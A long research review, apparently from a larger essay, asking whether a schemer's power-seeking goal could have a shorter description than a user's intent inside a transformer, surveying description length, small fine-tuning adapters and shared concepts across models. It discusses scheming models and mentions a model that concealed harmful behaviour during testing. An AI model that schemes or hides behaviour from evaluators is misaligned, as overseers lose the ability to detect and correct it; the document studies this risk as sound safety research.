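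Goals don't grow with the dataset. Swapping a machine's outputs reversed the order of the hydrogen goal and the user's intent, and the same trick works here. Suppose we exchange the probabilities that any asymptotically optimal code gives to two functions. No length changes by more than the original difference between the two, so the new code is also asymptotically optimal, but it ranks the two functions in the opposite order. A transformer's ability to imitate a universal machine therefore doesn't determine which of two goals is shorter for it.

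Shaw and colleagues also examine how much their guarantee weakens when a network's weights are measured in more ordinary ways. If each layer has its own weights, as in most transformers, the upper bound on the length grows with the number of layers, because a step that the machine repeats 40 times needs 40 copies. Storing the program in the feed-forward weights instead of in extra tokens requires, in their construction, a number of weights that grows with the square of the program's length. A cleverer construction might do better, but these results suggest that counting weights, as Carlsmith does, may give quite different lengths from counting the bits of a program, even within one network.

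### Short solutions that training does not find

A guarantee about the shortest solution is useful only if training can find that solution. Shaw and colleagues tested whether it can on parity, using a version of their code that gradient descent can optimize. This version gives each weight a range of possible values instead of one exact value, so weights that don't need to be precise take few bits to encode. Weights that cluster around a few shared values also take few bits.

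The training set had 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 bits, and the test used strings of 21 to 40. The network had 42 layers, enough to go through the longest strings one bit per layer. Shaw and colleagues trained it from random weights. They also wrote a program for parity and compiled it into weights. The program goes through the string and flips a running answer at every 1.

| Starting weights | What training minimised | Length of model | Accuracy on longer strings |
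|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction error only | Not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Total description length | About 2.8 million bits | 60.4% |
| Compiled by hand | Total description length | About 870 bits | 100% |

All three networks were right on every training string. The two that started from random weights had learned little that carried over to longer strings, where guessing would score about 50%.

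The measure of length worked, since the solution with by far the lowest total was also the one that generalised. Training failed to reach that solution even though the same network could represent it and the training objective was explicitly to minimise description length, which is not the objective in ordinary training.

If training selected solutions by this measure, it would almost never find the weights it did. Even with a selection strength s of only 0.001, a difference of 2.8 million bits would favor the compiled solution by about 2^2800 to 1. The true difference could be smaller, because 2.8 million bits is the length of the weights that training found, and the function they compute may have a much shorter description. Even so, gradient descent clearly doesn't sample solutions in proportion to 2^(−length) in this code.

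Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a much smaller network that only had to copy four bits. Their hand-made solution had a total length of about 99 bits, while the best that training found from random weights was 337. The hand-made network's weights clustered around several values, but in the trained network the learned prior had collapsed into a single broad peak, so precise weights took more bits to encode. A better training method might avoid this. A second optimiser did no better on parity, but they didn't search all the possible starting points and settings.

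Parity is also an unusually difficult case. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so a rule that ignores even one bit does no better than guessing, and training gets little reward for partial progress. Goals may be different, because a model that cares somewhat about what its user wants may already do better than one that doesn't care at all, and training could then reach the full goal in small steps. The length of a schemer's goal doesn't settle whether training can reach it this way. An argument that a schemer's goal is the shortest one available must therefore also show that training can reach it, and so must an argument that the intended goal is the shortest.

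### What random networks compute

Studying untrained networks avoids the question of what training finds. The length L(f) = −log2 P(f) depends only on how often random weights compute the function f, and experimenters can estimate it for very simple functions. They then compare it with an independent measure of simplicity.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2025) studies functions that take seven bits and return one. Seven bits have 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 outputs. The paper measures a function's simplicity by how well a Lempel-Ziv method, related to the one in zip files, compresses that string. A network with random weights is more likely to compute a given compressible function than a given complex one, by enough to offset the far greater number of complex functions. When the initial weights are more spread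 out, this bias weakens and trained networks generalise worse. However, these were plain feed-forward networks without attention.

Goldblum and colleagues (2023) tested transformers in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They generated ten-bit sequences from copies of the language model GPT-2 with random weights. They measured the complexity of each sequence by the length of its shortest program in a tiny language, where a program is a string of bits that the machine repeats until it has ten. Ten zeros have a length of 1, because the program is 0, and 0101010101 has a length of 2, because the program is 01. The models produced sequences with short programs exponentially more often. Because the language can express only repetition, the experiment shows that untrained transformers tend to repeat themselves, but not that they favour simple sequences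 in general.

*Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) measures the complexity of the functions that random networks compute by how rapidly the output varies as the input changes, the degree of the polynomials needed to approximate the function, and how well the outputs compress. Common components such as ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero), layer normalisation and connections that skip layers all push random networks towards simple functions. With other components or larger weights, random networks can favour complex functions instead. The preference for simple functions therefore depends on the network's design, and transformers have it because of their components.

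Constant or repetitive outputs are simple by all of these measures, as they would be by almost any measure. Nobody has compared the measures on functions that they rank differently, such as the two rules for the 20 bits, where the choice of measure would matter for goals.

### From strings of symbols to goals

None of these methods yet gives a length for a goal about the world. The hydrogen goal and the user's intent are far too improbable in random networks to measure by sampling, because even a billion draws can be expected to produce a particular function only if its length is about 30 bits or less.

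RASP and C-RASP have a different limitation, which is that a person has to write the program. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP or any other programming language. A program for either goal, written from scratch, would also need much of a world model. Proofs that a task has no C-RASP program don't help either, because they concern tasks with one correct answer for each string. A goal determines an answer only when combined with beliefs about the world and a way of choosing actions.

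The languages are more informative about how a model might combine parts it already has. In C-RASP, choosing between two counts according to a condition takes a single operation. By analogy, a switch from helping to taking power could have a very short description in a network that already contained both behaviours and a way to recognise the opportunity. Working out a plan over many dependent steps should need a much longer description, unless the network can write the steps down. But most of the description of either goal would be needed to specify the concepts it uses, because an untrained transformer has none of them.

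## How many bits does it take to give a pretrained model a goal?

A few dozen bits may be enough, if telling a model what to do in plain English counts as giving it a goal. Adapting real models to a task has taken from about 200 bits to billions, depending on the method and on what researchers counted. These figures are all upper limits on K(g | w), the number of bits needed to specify a goal g given the pretrained model w. They are also figures for changing a model's behaviour, and giving it a lasting goal may take more bits.

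### Measuring behaviour instead of strings

Kolmogorov complexity requires a program to reproduce its target exactly, which is too strict for a model that gets most answers right. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a more forgiving measure. A task T consists of a set of inputs, the probability of each, and a rule that scores answers. The complexity of the task given a model w is the length of the shortest program that reaches an average score of at least δ when it can use the model:

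C(T, δ | w) = min { length(P) : average score of P with access to w ≥ δ }

For school maths problems, δ might be 90% correct. A program that can't use a pretrained model has to contain everything it needs to read English and plan a calculation, while one that can may need little more than a good prompt.

No algorithm computes this quantity either, and having only upper limits makes goals hard to compare. If the shortest known program for one goal is 30 bits long and the shortest known for another is 60, the shortest possible program for the second goal could still be shorter than the one for the first.

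### The code length of an instruction

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so it also gives every text a length:

L(x) = −log2 p(x1) − log2 p(x2 | x1) − log2 p(x3 | x1, x2) − …

A token with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits to L(x). Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can compress the text to almost exactly L(x) bits if the sender and the receiver both have the model. *LLMZip* (2023) divides L(x) by the number of characters to get an upper limit on the information per character of English text.

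Here is the calculation for two short goals. The probabilities are invented, and each word is treated as one token.

| "Maximise hydrogen." | Bits | "Follow the user's intent." | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise (1 in 4,096) | 12 | Follow (1 in 1,024) | 10 |
| hydrogen (1 in 16,384) | 14 | the (1 in 4) | 2 |
| full stop (1 in 4) | 2 | user's (1 in 64) | 6 |
| | | intent (1 in 32) | 5 |
| | | full stop (1 in 2) | 1 |
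| Total | 28 | Total | 24 |

With these numbers, the user's intent is 4 bits shorter, which gives it odds of 16 to 1 under the simplicity prior. Other ways of counting make the hydrogen goal shorter. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) considers two rough rates for English descriptions, one bit per character and ten bits per word. At one bit per character, the hydrogen goal takes 18 bits and the intent goal takes 25. At ten bits per word, they take 20 and 40.

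The text before the instruction also affects the goal's length. After a page about rocket fuel, "hydrogen" might have a probability of 1 in 4, which would cut the hydrogen goal from 28 bits to 16. Paraphrases shorten a goal too. If 64 equally probable sentences all express the same goal, their combined probability is 64 times that of each one, so the goal is effectively 6 bits shorter than each sentence.

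It isn't obvious that training would favour goals that are short in this sense. "Maximise hydrogen" has a low probability because people rarely write it, which doesn't imply that a pointer to hydrogen takes up more of a network's weights than a pointer to the user's intent. The length of an instruction is also an upper limit on K(g | w) only if the model acts on the instruction. A model fresh from pretraining predicts text, so it might continue an instruction by writing another one. A complete program also has to include code that loads the model, adds the prompt and collects the answer. This code takes 3,704 bits in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments, far more than either goal, but it cancels in a comparison if both goals use the same code.

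### Prompts as programs

A prompt can specify a program as well as name a concept. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that a single fixed-size transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The prompt lists simple operations, such as moving left on a tape or jumping to another line if the current cell contains a 1. The network carries them out one at a time and writes down each step. Qiu and colleagues designed the network's weights themselves, as Shaw and colleagues did for their universal transformer, so the proof doesn't show that training would produce such a network.

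Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, converted a universal Turing machine with only 15 states and two symbols into 2,027 rules. Each rule reads two symbols and writes one or two new ones. They found a single system prompt (text that comes before the user's input) with which an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, applied every rule correctly. The model always chose its most probable token, and a modified decoding procedure let it process a string of any length by adding its output to the end of the string. Under these conditions, the prompted model can run any program.

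A trained language model can therefore act as a universal reference machine whose programs are prompts. Universality alone doesn't favour either goal, so it would be more useful to know whether a prompt's length predicts anything about the model's behaviour when given that prompt.

Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, found that it does for image classifiers. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Someone who wants to sort photographs writes a description of each class, and CLIP assigns each photograph to the class whose description fits it best. Akinwande and colleagues built descriptions token by token, always adding the token that most improved accuracy on the training images. They then measured the length of the finished descriptions with a separate language model, LLaMA-7B. By a standard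 theorem of learning theory, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √[(L + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)]

Here n is the number of training images and L is the code length in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 50,000 images and δ = 1%, a 200-bit prompt adds about 4 percentage points to the limit, and a 1,600-bit prompt adds about 11.

| Test | Actual test error | Limit, language model as prior | Limit, all tokens equally likely |
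|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes), prompts found by search | 2.8% | 6.3% | 12.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), prompts written by people | 25.6% | 31.9% | 44.8% |

The theorem allows any prior fixed in advance, so both priors give valid limits, but the language model's are much closer to the truth. The language model seems to be a better code for useful prompts than one that gives every token the same number of bits. When Akinwande and colleagues gave some of the training images random labels, the search couldn't find prompts that fitted them, as one would expect if there are few short prompts. The limits hold only if CLIP hadn't already learned from the images used to choose the prompts. This hasn't been checked, and CLIP's developers haven't disclosed its training data.

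The theorem covers only new images from the same source as the training images, so a similar result for language models wouldn't rule out schemers.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how long a program has to be to adapt a pretrained language model to a task. Before adaptation, their three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. A 4,358-bit program raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised the 7B version's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The shortest programs in the study generally used prompts. If these two did, their prompts took up about 650 and 290 bits respectively, and the rest was Python.

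### Small changes to the weights

One can also describe a behaviour by the change to the weights that produces it. Listing a new 16-bit value for every weight of a model with 7.6 billion weights would take about 122 billion bits, but much smaller changes are often enough to produce the behaviour.

In early work on this, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained only 200 numbers and used a random projection to spread them across all the weights of the language model RoBERTa:

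new weights = old weights + P z

Here z is the list of 200 trained numbers and P is a fixed random matrix. Training those 200 numbers was enough to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. A task's intrinsic dimension is how many trained numbers it needs. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that pretraining lowers the intrinsic dimension, and that it tends to be lower for larger models.

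LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a more common method. It adds the product of two thin matrices to each of a model's weight matrices. At rank one, the smallest setting, these are a single column and a single row. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has almost 17 million entries, but a rank-one change to it takes 8,192 numbers. A model has many such matrices, so even a rank-one adapter for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has about 3 million numbers (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*).

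Morris and colleagues made the adapter far smaller. For each weight matrix W, they change only its two strongest directions, which they find by a standard decomposition of the matrix into U, Σ and V:

W′ = W + UΣ(v1P1 + v2P2 + …)Vᵀ

The matrices P1, P2 and so on are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v1, v2 and so on, which many weight matrices can share. The best-known run used 13 of these numbers for the whole model, or 208 bits at 16 bits each.

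A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that is added to the activations at some layer while the model runs, without changing the weights. If the model represents each token by 4,096 numbers, the vector also has 4,096 numbers.

| Change | Numbers to store | Bits at 16 per number |
|---|---|---|
| 13-number adapter | 13 | 208 |
| Random projection, RoBERTa | 200 | 3,200 |
| Steering vector, width 4,096 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
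| Rank-one adapter, Llama 3 8B | about 3 million | about 48 million |

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by reinforcement learning. They report that it solved 76% of the test problems before training, 91% after training only 13 numbers, and 95% after training 120. The gain from 13 numbers may be smaller, because another table in the paper gives 88.2% before training, a figure taken from earlier work, and 91.8% after. The gain was clearer on harder problems. Across six maths tests, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers, which is about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights.

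The figure of 208 bits leaves out the code that builds the adapter. The random matrices add little to that code, since a short program can regenerate them from a seed. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues' script for ordinary LoRA takes 8,376 bits. The model had also already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so 208 bits is not a measurement for a purely pretrained model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

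When the model learned from worked solutions instead of rewards, 13 numbers brought it to only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution contains many details that don't affect whether the answer is right, and that a small adapter has no room for them. A right-or-wrong reward contains at most one bit, which records whether the answer is right.

Each of these behaviours can be encoded in other ways, which can give different counts. For example, if someone made a steering vector by subtracting the model's activations on one sentence from its activations on another, a program could store the two sentences and recompute the vector. Not counting the code, this might take 100 bits, compared with 65,536 for storing the vector itself.

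Even a change to every weight can have a short description. Suppose Alice fine-tunes a model on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and Bob has the original model, the training code and the questions, but not the answers. Alice sends the first answer in a code based on the model's prediction. Both train their copies on that answer, then repeat this for each remaining answer. At the end, Bob has exactly Alice's model. If the model gave each correct answer a probability of one half, she sent 1,000 bits, however many weights changed. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use this scheme to measure how much a model learns in fine-tuning. From the total Alice sent, they subtract the bits needed to encode the same number of new answers using the final model. The remainder is what the model has absorbed. For random answers it is zero on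 average, because they teach the model nothing that helps with new questions.

### Does the reference machine still matter?

The reference machine still matters when the model is given, though perhaps less. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python as their machine and don't count any of its libraries toward the description length. They acknowledge that one could abuse this rule by hiding an entire program in a library, which would leave almost nothing to count. A goal built into the reference machine has a short description for the same reason.

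Arguably, a pretrained model makes the choice of machine less important, though the experiments above don't test this. Suppose one machine accepts goals in English, another accepts them in Python, and both can run the same pretrained model. Without the model, a translator from English to Python would have to define many English words. With it, the translator needs only some code to call the model and a prompt like "Write this as Python:", which takes about 20 bits at one bit per character. In general, the translation constant given the model w can't be much larger than the constant without it, and may be far smaller if w already contains both languages.

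Suppose that translation takes 50 bits in each direction. The gap between two goals can then change by at most 100 bits from one machine to the other, compared with 600 bits in the earlier example. That is still more than the 50 bits that Carlsmith thinks could separate two goals. But the gap also shrinks when the model is given. If 28 bits are enough to specify "Maximise hydrogen" and 24 are enough for "Follow the user's intent", the gap between them is at most 28 bits. Whether the choice of machine can still reverse the order depends on whether the translation constant shrinks more than the gap does, and nobody has measured this for goals.

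The argument has other weak points. The translator in the invariance theorem has to be right for every program, while a language model makes mistakes. The argument also covers only languages the model can read, whereas gradient descent changes weights. A model that translates English into Python well may be unable to translate an English sentence into a change to its own weights. If training favours goals that need only a small change to the weights, we can infer little about which goals those are from how easily the model translates between English and Python.

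### Training changes what is short

Researchers can deliberately change which things a network learns easily. McCoy and Griffiths call their method for this inductive bias distillation. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023), they apply it to language in three steps:

1. They define a probability distribution over possible languages.
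2. They sample many languages from it.
3. They train a network on these samples so that it becomes good at learning a new language of the same kind, which is called meta-learning.

The distribution in the first step acts as a simplicity prior. If it gives one language a probability of 1/8 and another 1/1,024, the aim is a network that learns as if the first were 3 bits long and the second 10. A researcher can aim for the opposite preference in the same architecture by choosing a different distribution. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same procedure for concepts instead of languages. If the procedure works as intended, it in effect lets a researcher build a chosen reference machine by training a network instead of writing rules.

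Ordinary training also changes these lengths, even when nobody intends it to. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared versions of the same models from different stages of training. No program they tried got Olmo 3 7B with random weights to solve more than 1.1% of GSM8K problems. After pretraining, it could solve 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. For SmolLM3, a smaller model, the best score after pretraining took about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. After the developers fine-tuned the models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the scores. Some of this drop in length may be because the fine-tuning data included GSM8K's training problems.

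The length of a goal in a pretrained model is only a starting value, because each round of fine-tuning can make some behaviours shorter to describe. The behaviours that training has already shortened may influence which ones the next round produces. The order of the training data could then affect which goal the model ends up with, as in Hubinger's picture of high path dependence.

### Behaviour is not yet a goal

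Task complexity depends only on scores, so a program that turned the model into a high-scoring schemer would count just as much as one that gave it the intended goal. A task complexity of 4,358 bits therefore can't be the description length of one particular goal.

Another probable reason the behaviours in these experiments take so few bits is that the models could already produce them. Donoway and colleagues distinguish eliciting a capability a model already has from teaching it a new one, and argue from theory and toy models that eliciting takes far less information. Suppose a model has 1,024 equally likely readings of what a task requires. One example that fits only a single reading removes ten bits of uncertainty, and the model can then do the task without learning anything new about the world. Morris and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the 13 numbers. The knowledge may already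 be in the model, so training only has to change its style, for instance by getting it to write longer answers.

A prompt to maximise hydrogen could work the same way. The model might write a competent plan for producing hydrogen because it can write plans for many things, then drop the subject when the conversation ends or the user asks for something else. A schemer's goal has to last across conversations, survive further training, and guide the model's choices even when nobody has mentioned hydrogen.

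A lasting goal might still take few bits to specify. If a single component determines which concept the model pursues in every context, a small change to that component could replace the goal everywhere, and 208 bits might be more than enough. If the model's aims depend on many separate habits, one for each kind of situation, a lasting change would take many more bits. Researchers could investigate this by installing a behaviour with the smallest update they can find, then checking whether it persists in unrelated tasks, under contrary instructions and after more training.

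## Do a transformer's concepts match human ones?

A transformer's concepts probably match human ones in broad outline, but nobody has shown that they match in the details a goal might depend on. If a pretrained model has the same concept of the user's intent as its developers, a pointer to that concept can be very short. If the model has different concepts, the goal has to define the user's intent using the concepts it has, which could take thousands of bits or more.

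### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth has done most to develop, is that very different learners studying the same world end up with roughly the same concepts. "Tree" is a useful concept for a person or a robot because knowing that something is a tree helps them predict a good deal about it. The concept "tree or teapot" is much less useful, so few learners would benefit from a short name for it.

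If the hypothesis is true, the choice of language matters much less. Translation constants become enormous when one language has a word for the user's intent and the other has to define it from scratch. But if two languages share 500,000 concepts, 19 bits are enough to specify any one of them in either language. A goal that consists of one shared concept therefore takes at most 19 bits in each language, plus a fixed cost for "pursue this", so the lengths of two such goals can't differ by more than 19 bits in either. Which goal is shorter could still depend on the language, because different concepts may have the shortest names in each.

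People's ability to communicate is some evidence for the hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. If each of three examples rules out all but one in a hundred possible meanings, together they supply about 20 bits. That is enough to choose among a million concepts the baby already has, but far too little to define a new one. Babies must therefore have most of the candidate meanings before they hear the word, and these must be similar to adults' concepts.

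Babies and adults also have similar brains, so this is weaker evidence about transformers. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a more general difficulty, which they credit to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Two models can make exactly the same predictions about the world with completely different internal structures. Their theorem gives conditions that guarantee a concept from one model can be recovered from the other.

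### When is translation guaranteed?

Suppose Alice and Bob both observe two parts of the world, X1 and X2. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, which is something the agent infers instead of observing directly. Alice's is Λ_A and Bob's is Λ_B. For example, X1 and X2 could be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium, and Alice's latent could be the gas's temperature. The theorem has three conditions:

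1. Agreement: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X1 and X2.
2. Mediation: each agent's latent explains everything that connects the two parts, so that P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ). Once Alice knows the temperature, the state of one chunk gives her no further information about the other.
3. Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine Alice's latent, so that Λ_A = f1(X1) = f2(X2). Alice can measure the temperature in either chunk.

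Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. They prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is the temperature, redundancy means that both chunks contain it. Bob's latent mediates between the chunks, so all the information they share goes through it. His latent must therefore contain the temperature too, even if he has never heard of temperature.

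The converse also holds. Bob can use either X1 or X2 itself as his latent, because each trivially explains everything that connects X1 to X2. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers every choice Bob could make, her latent must be computable from X1 alone and from X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents' latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and the guarantee weakens by a known amount. Let ε_med be the error in mediation and ε_red the error in redundancy, both in bits. The uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent once we know Bob's is then at most

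ε_med + 2 ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether most of the flips were heads, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, so seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only about 0.058 bits about the majority Carol noted. Mediation holds exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the majority she noted to within about 0.12 bits.

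Most of that uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half, where heads and tails are almost equally likely to be the majority. A low average can hide complete failure in a few cases. If Bob's latent settled a yes-or-no question for Alice in 99% of situations and gave no information in the other 1%, the average uncertainty would be 0.01 bits. For a goal, that 1% could be the situations that matter.

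The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, and that translation could be very long. If Bob's latent is a complete record of every molecule in the first chunk, it determines the temperature, but the program that computes the temperature from it has to contain the whole rule for doing so. Even when both latents are natural, one could be a scrambled version of the other. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a reason to expect shorter translations. A natural latent contains the least information that can explain the connection between the parts, so a system that can pass on only a limited amount of information should often represent it. They add that this question wasn't the main focus of their paper.

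Natural latents don't always exist, either. An exact one exists only if each of the two parts determines the value of some variable and the parts are independent given that value. The user's intent might come close in a long conversation, since each half should reveal what the user wants. But one half may be too ambiguous to determine the intent, and the halves would still be correlated through the user's mood and writing style. Both conditions would therefore hold only approximately, and nobody has measured the errors.

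### Do different networks learn similar representations?

If natural abstractions exist, networks with different designs and training data should represent things in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that they increasingly do, and are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and inputs with similar lists are close together. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more visual tasks were also more alike in which images they placed close together.

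Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision model placed closest to it. They then found the ten captions that the language model placed closest to that image's caption, and counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. Unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours. More capable language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16, or between one and two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with large differences left to explain.

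Earlier researchers had found that language models trained on text place colours at distances that closely match how different the colours look to people. Huh and colleagues reproduced this, and got roughly the same layout by counting which colours occur together in photographs.

Much of the later work has been about how to measure similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that some measures give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks have more numbers that can match by chance, and deeper networks have more layers to search for the best match. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which captions went with which images and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced.

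Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between one standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that 1,024 images are too few to reveal fine distinctions. In a collection that small, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. When they expanded the collection to 15 million images, the vision model could find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same model of car in any pose. Agreement between vision and language models almost disappeared, though vision models still agreed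 well with each other, as did language models. When they counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable at every collection size. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

They also report that among recent language models, agreement no longer rises with capability as measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, reply that the trend continues if the captions are good enough. Across 21 language models, the correlation between knowledge and agreement was 0.46 on Wikipedia's captions and 0.66 on detailed captions people had written for the purpose.

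| Models compared | Pairs searched | Share of ten nearest neighbours in common |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and language, Wikipedia captions (Koepke and colleagues) | 1,024 | 13.5% |
| Vision and language, web captions (Koepke and colleagues) | 15 million | 0.8% |
| Vision and language, detailed captions (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | over 30% |
| Two vision models or two language models (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | about 50% |

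Better captions clearly help, but Herbst and colleagues also searched only 1,024 pairs, so the objection about fine detail still applies. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words on another set of images and found that agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words.

Agreement between language models may be more relevant to scheming than agreement between language and vision, and the results for it are more favourable to natural abstraction. When six language models read descriptions of images from a single category, such as one breed of dog, their rankings of which descriptions were most alike had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 (Koepke and colleagues). But the models had learned from similar text, most of it written by people. Their concepts are therefore more likely to resemble ours, but their agreement is weaker evidence that any learner would find the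 same concepts.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises a philosophical objection. It argues that similarity measures can't solve the disjunction problem of explaining why a representation means one thing and not a broader "this or that". Suppose something in a network responds to horses and to cows on dark nights. It could represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or represent "horse or cow on a dark night" and always be right. Two networks might agree on a thousand daylight photographs and still differ about this, just as people who say "green" and people who say "grue" agree about every emerald so far. A goal to protect horses would then lead the two networks to act differently.

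### Shared features and words inside a model

A more demanding test is to connect parts of different networks and see whether the combined network works. Huh and colleagues describe several such experiments. In one, researchers joined a vision model to a language model using only a single linear map between their representations, and the combined system could answer questions about images. In another, researchers found "Rosetta neurons", individual units that respond to the same visual patterns across many vision models.

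A linear map is a short translator by the standards of neural networks, which may have billions of weights. A map from lists of 1,024 numbers to lists of 4,096 has about 4.2 million entries, or 67 million bits at 16 bits each. That is still more than a million times the fifty bits by which Carlsmith thinks two goals might differ. But the same map translates every concept, so its length doesn't imply that translation favours one goal over another.

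Networks can also have categories that people don't normally use. *Asking without Telling* (2020) had a classifier sort the representations of two early language models, BERT and ELMo, into groups of its own. Some groups matched familiar categories, such as names of people. Others cut across the standard labels, for instance by separating large numbers from small ones. That distinction is easy to understand, but a method that tested only for the standard labels would have missed it.

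Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a set of representations in Anthropic's models that correspond to words the model could say. Their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the probability of each word, either immediately or later in the text. The effect depends on the context, so they average it over 1,000 prompts. This gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in the model's activations. If the activations point strongly in the direction for "fake", the model is disposed to say "fake" in many contexts, even if it never does so in the current one.

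The model uses these representations for reasoning as well as for preparing what to say. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning. Other parts of the network also read from and write to these representations more than they do with most others. In a model trained to write malicious code, the representations included "secretly" and "trick". When researchers tested a model's behaviour, words such as "fictional" sometimes appeared in its representations but not in its output, and removing these representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed.

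In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the representations it had formed during this training mostly reversed the improvement. At least some concepts with human names therefore seem to affect what a model does.

This supports the hope that human concepts are short for a transformer. If a vocabulary has 131,072 entries and each has its own direction, 17 bits are enough to pick one out. But the method starts from the vocabulary, so it can only find concepts that have words. The basic version only covers single-token words, and Gurnee and colleagues report that most of the model's features lie outside the set. "The user's intent" is a phrase, so the basic version has no direction for it, and a direction that makes a model say "intent"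 may not match the developers' concept in unusual cases.

### Which concepts does a learner find easy?

One can infer a learner's language from what it learns easily, without looking inside it. Psychologists do this with people, who presumably have some basic concepts, or primitives, from which they build others. A concept that takes few primitives to express should be easier to learn than one that takes many. Different primitives would make different concepts easy to learn, so which concepts a learner picks up easily is evidence about which primitives it has.

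Suppose a learner has one of two languages, and each operation takes two bits in either. Both languages have "and", "or" and "not", but the second also has "exactly one of".

| Concept | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 operation, 2 bits | 1 operation, 2 bits |
| Exactly one of A and B | (A or B) and not (A and B): 4 operations, 8 bits | 1 operation, 2 bits |

If each example rules out half the remaining possibilities, it supplies one bit. The first language then predicts that the learner needs six more examples to learn "exactly one of A and B" than to learn "A and B", while the second predicts no difference. Each observed learning time shifts the odds towards the language that predicted it better.

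Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman applied this approach to people in *The logical primitives of thought* (2016). They compared many possible sets of primitives by how well each predicted people's progress in learning a large number of concepts. A rich set of logical operations fitted better than a minimal set from which the rest can be built, so the language people use is not necessarily the one with the fewest primitives.

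Researchers can also check whether primitives inferred from one group of concepts predict how hard other concepts are, so "short" can mean more than "likely" here.

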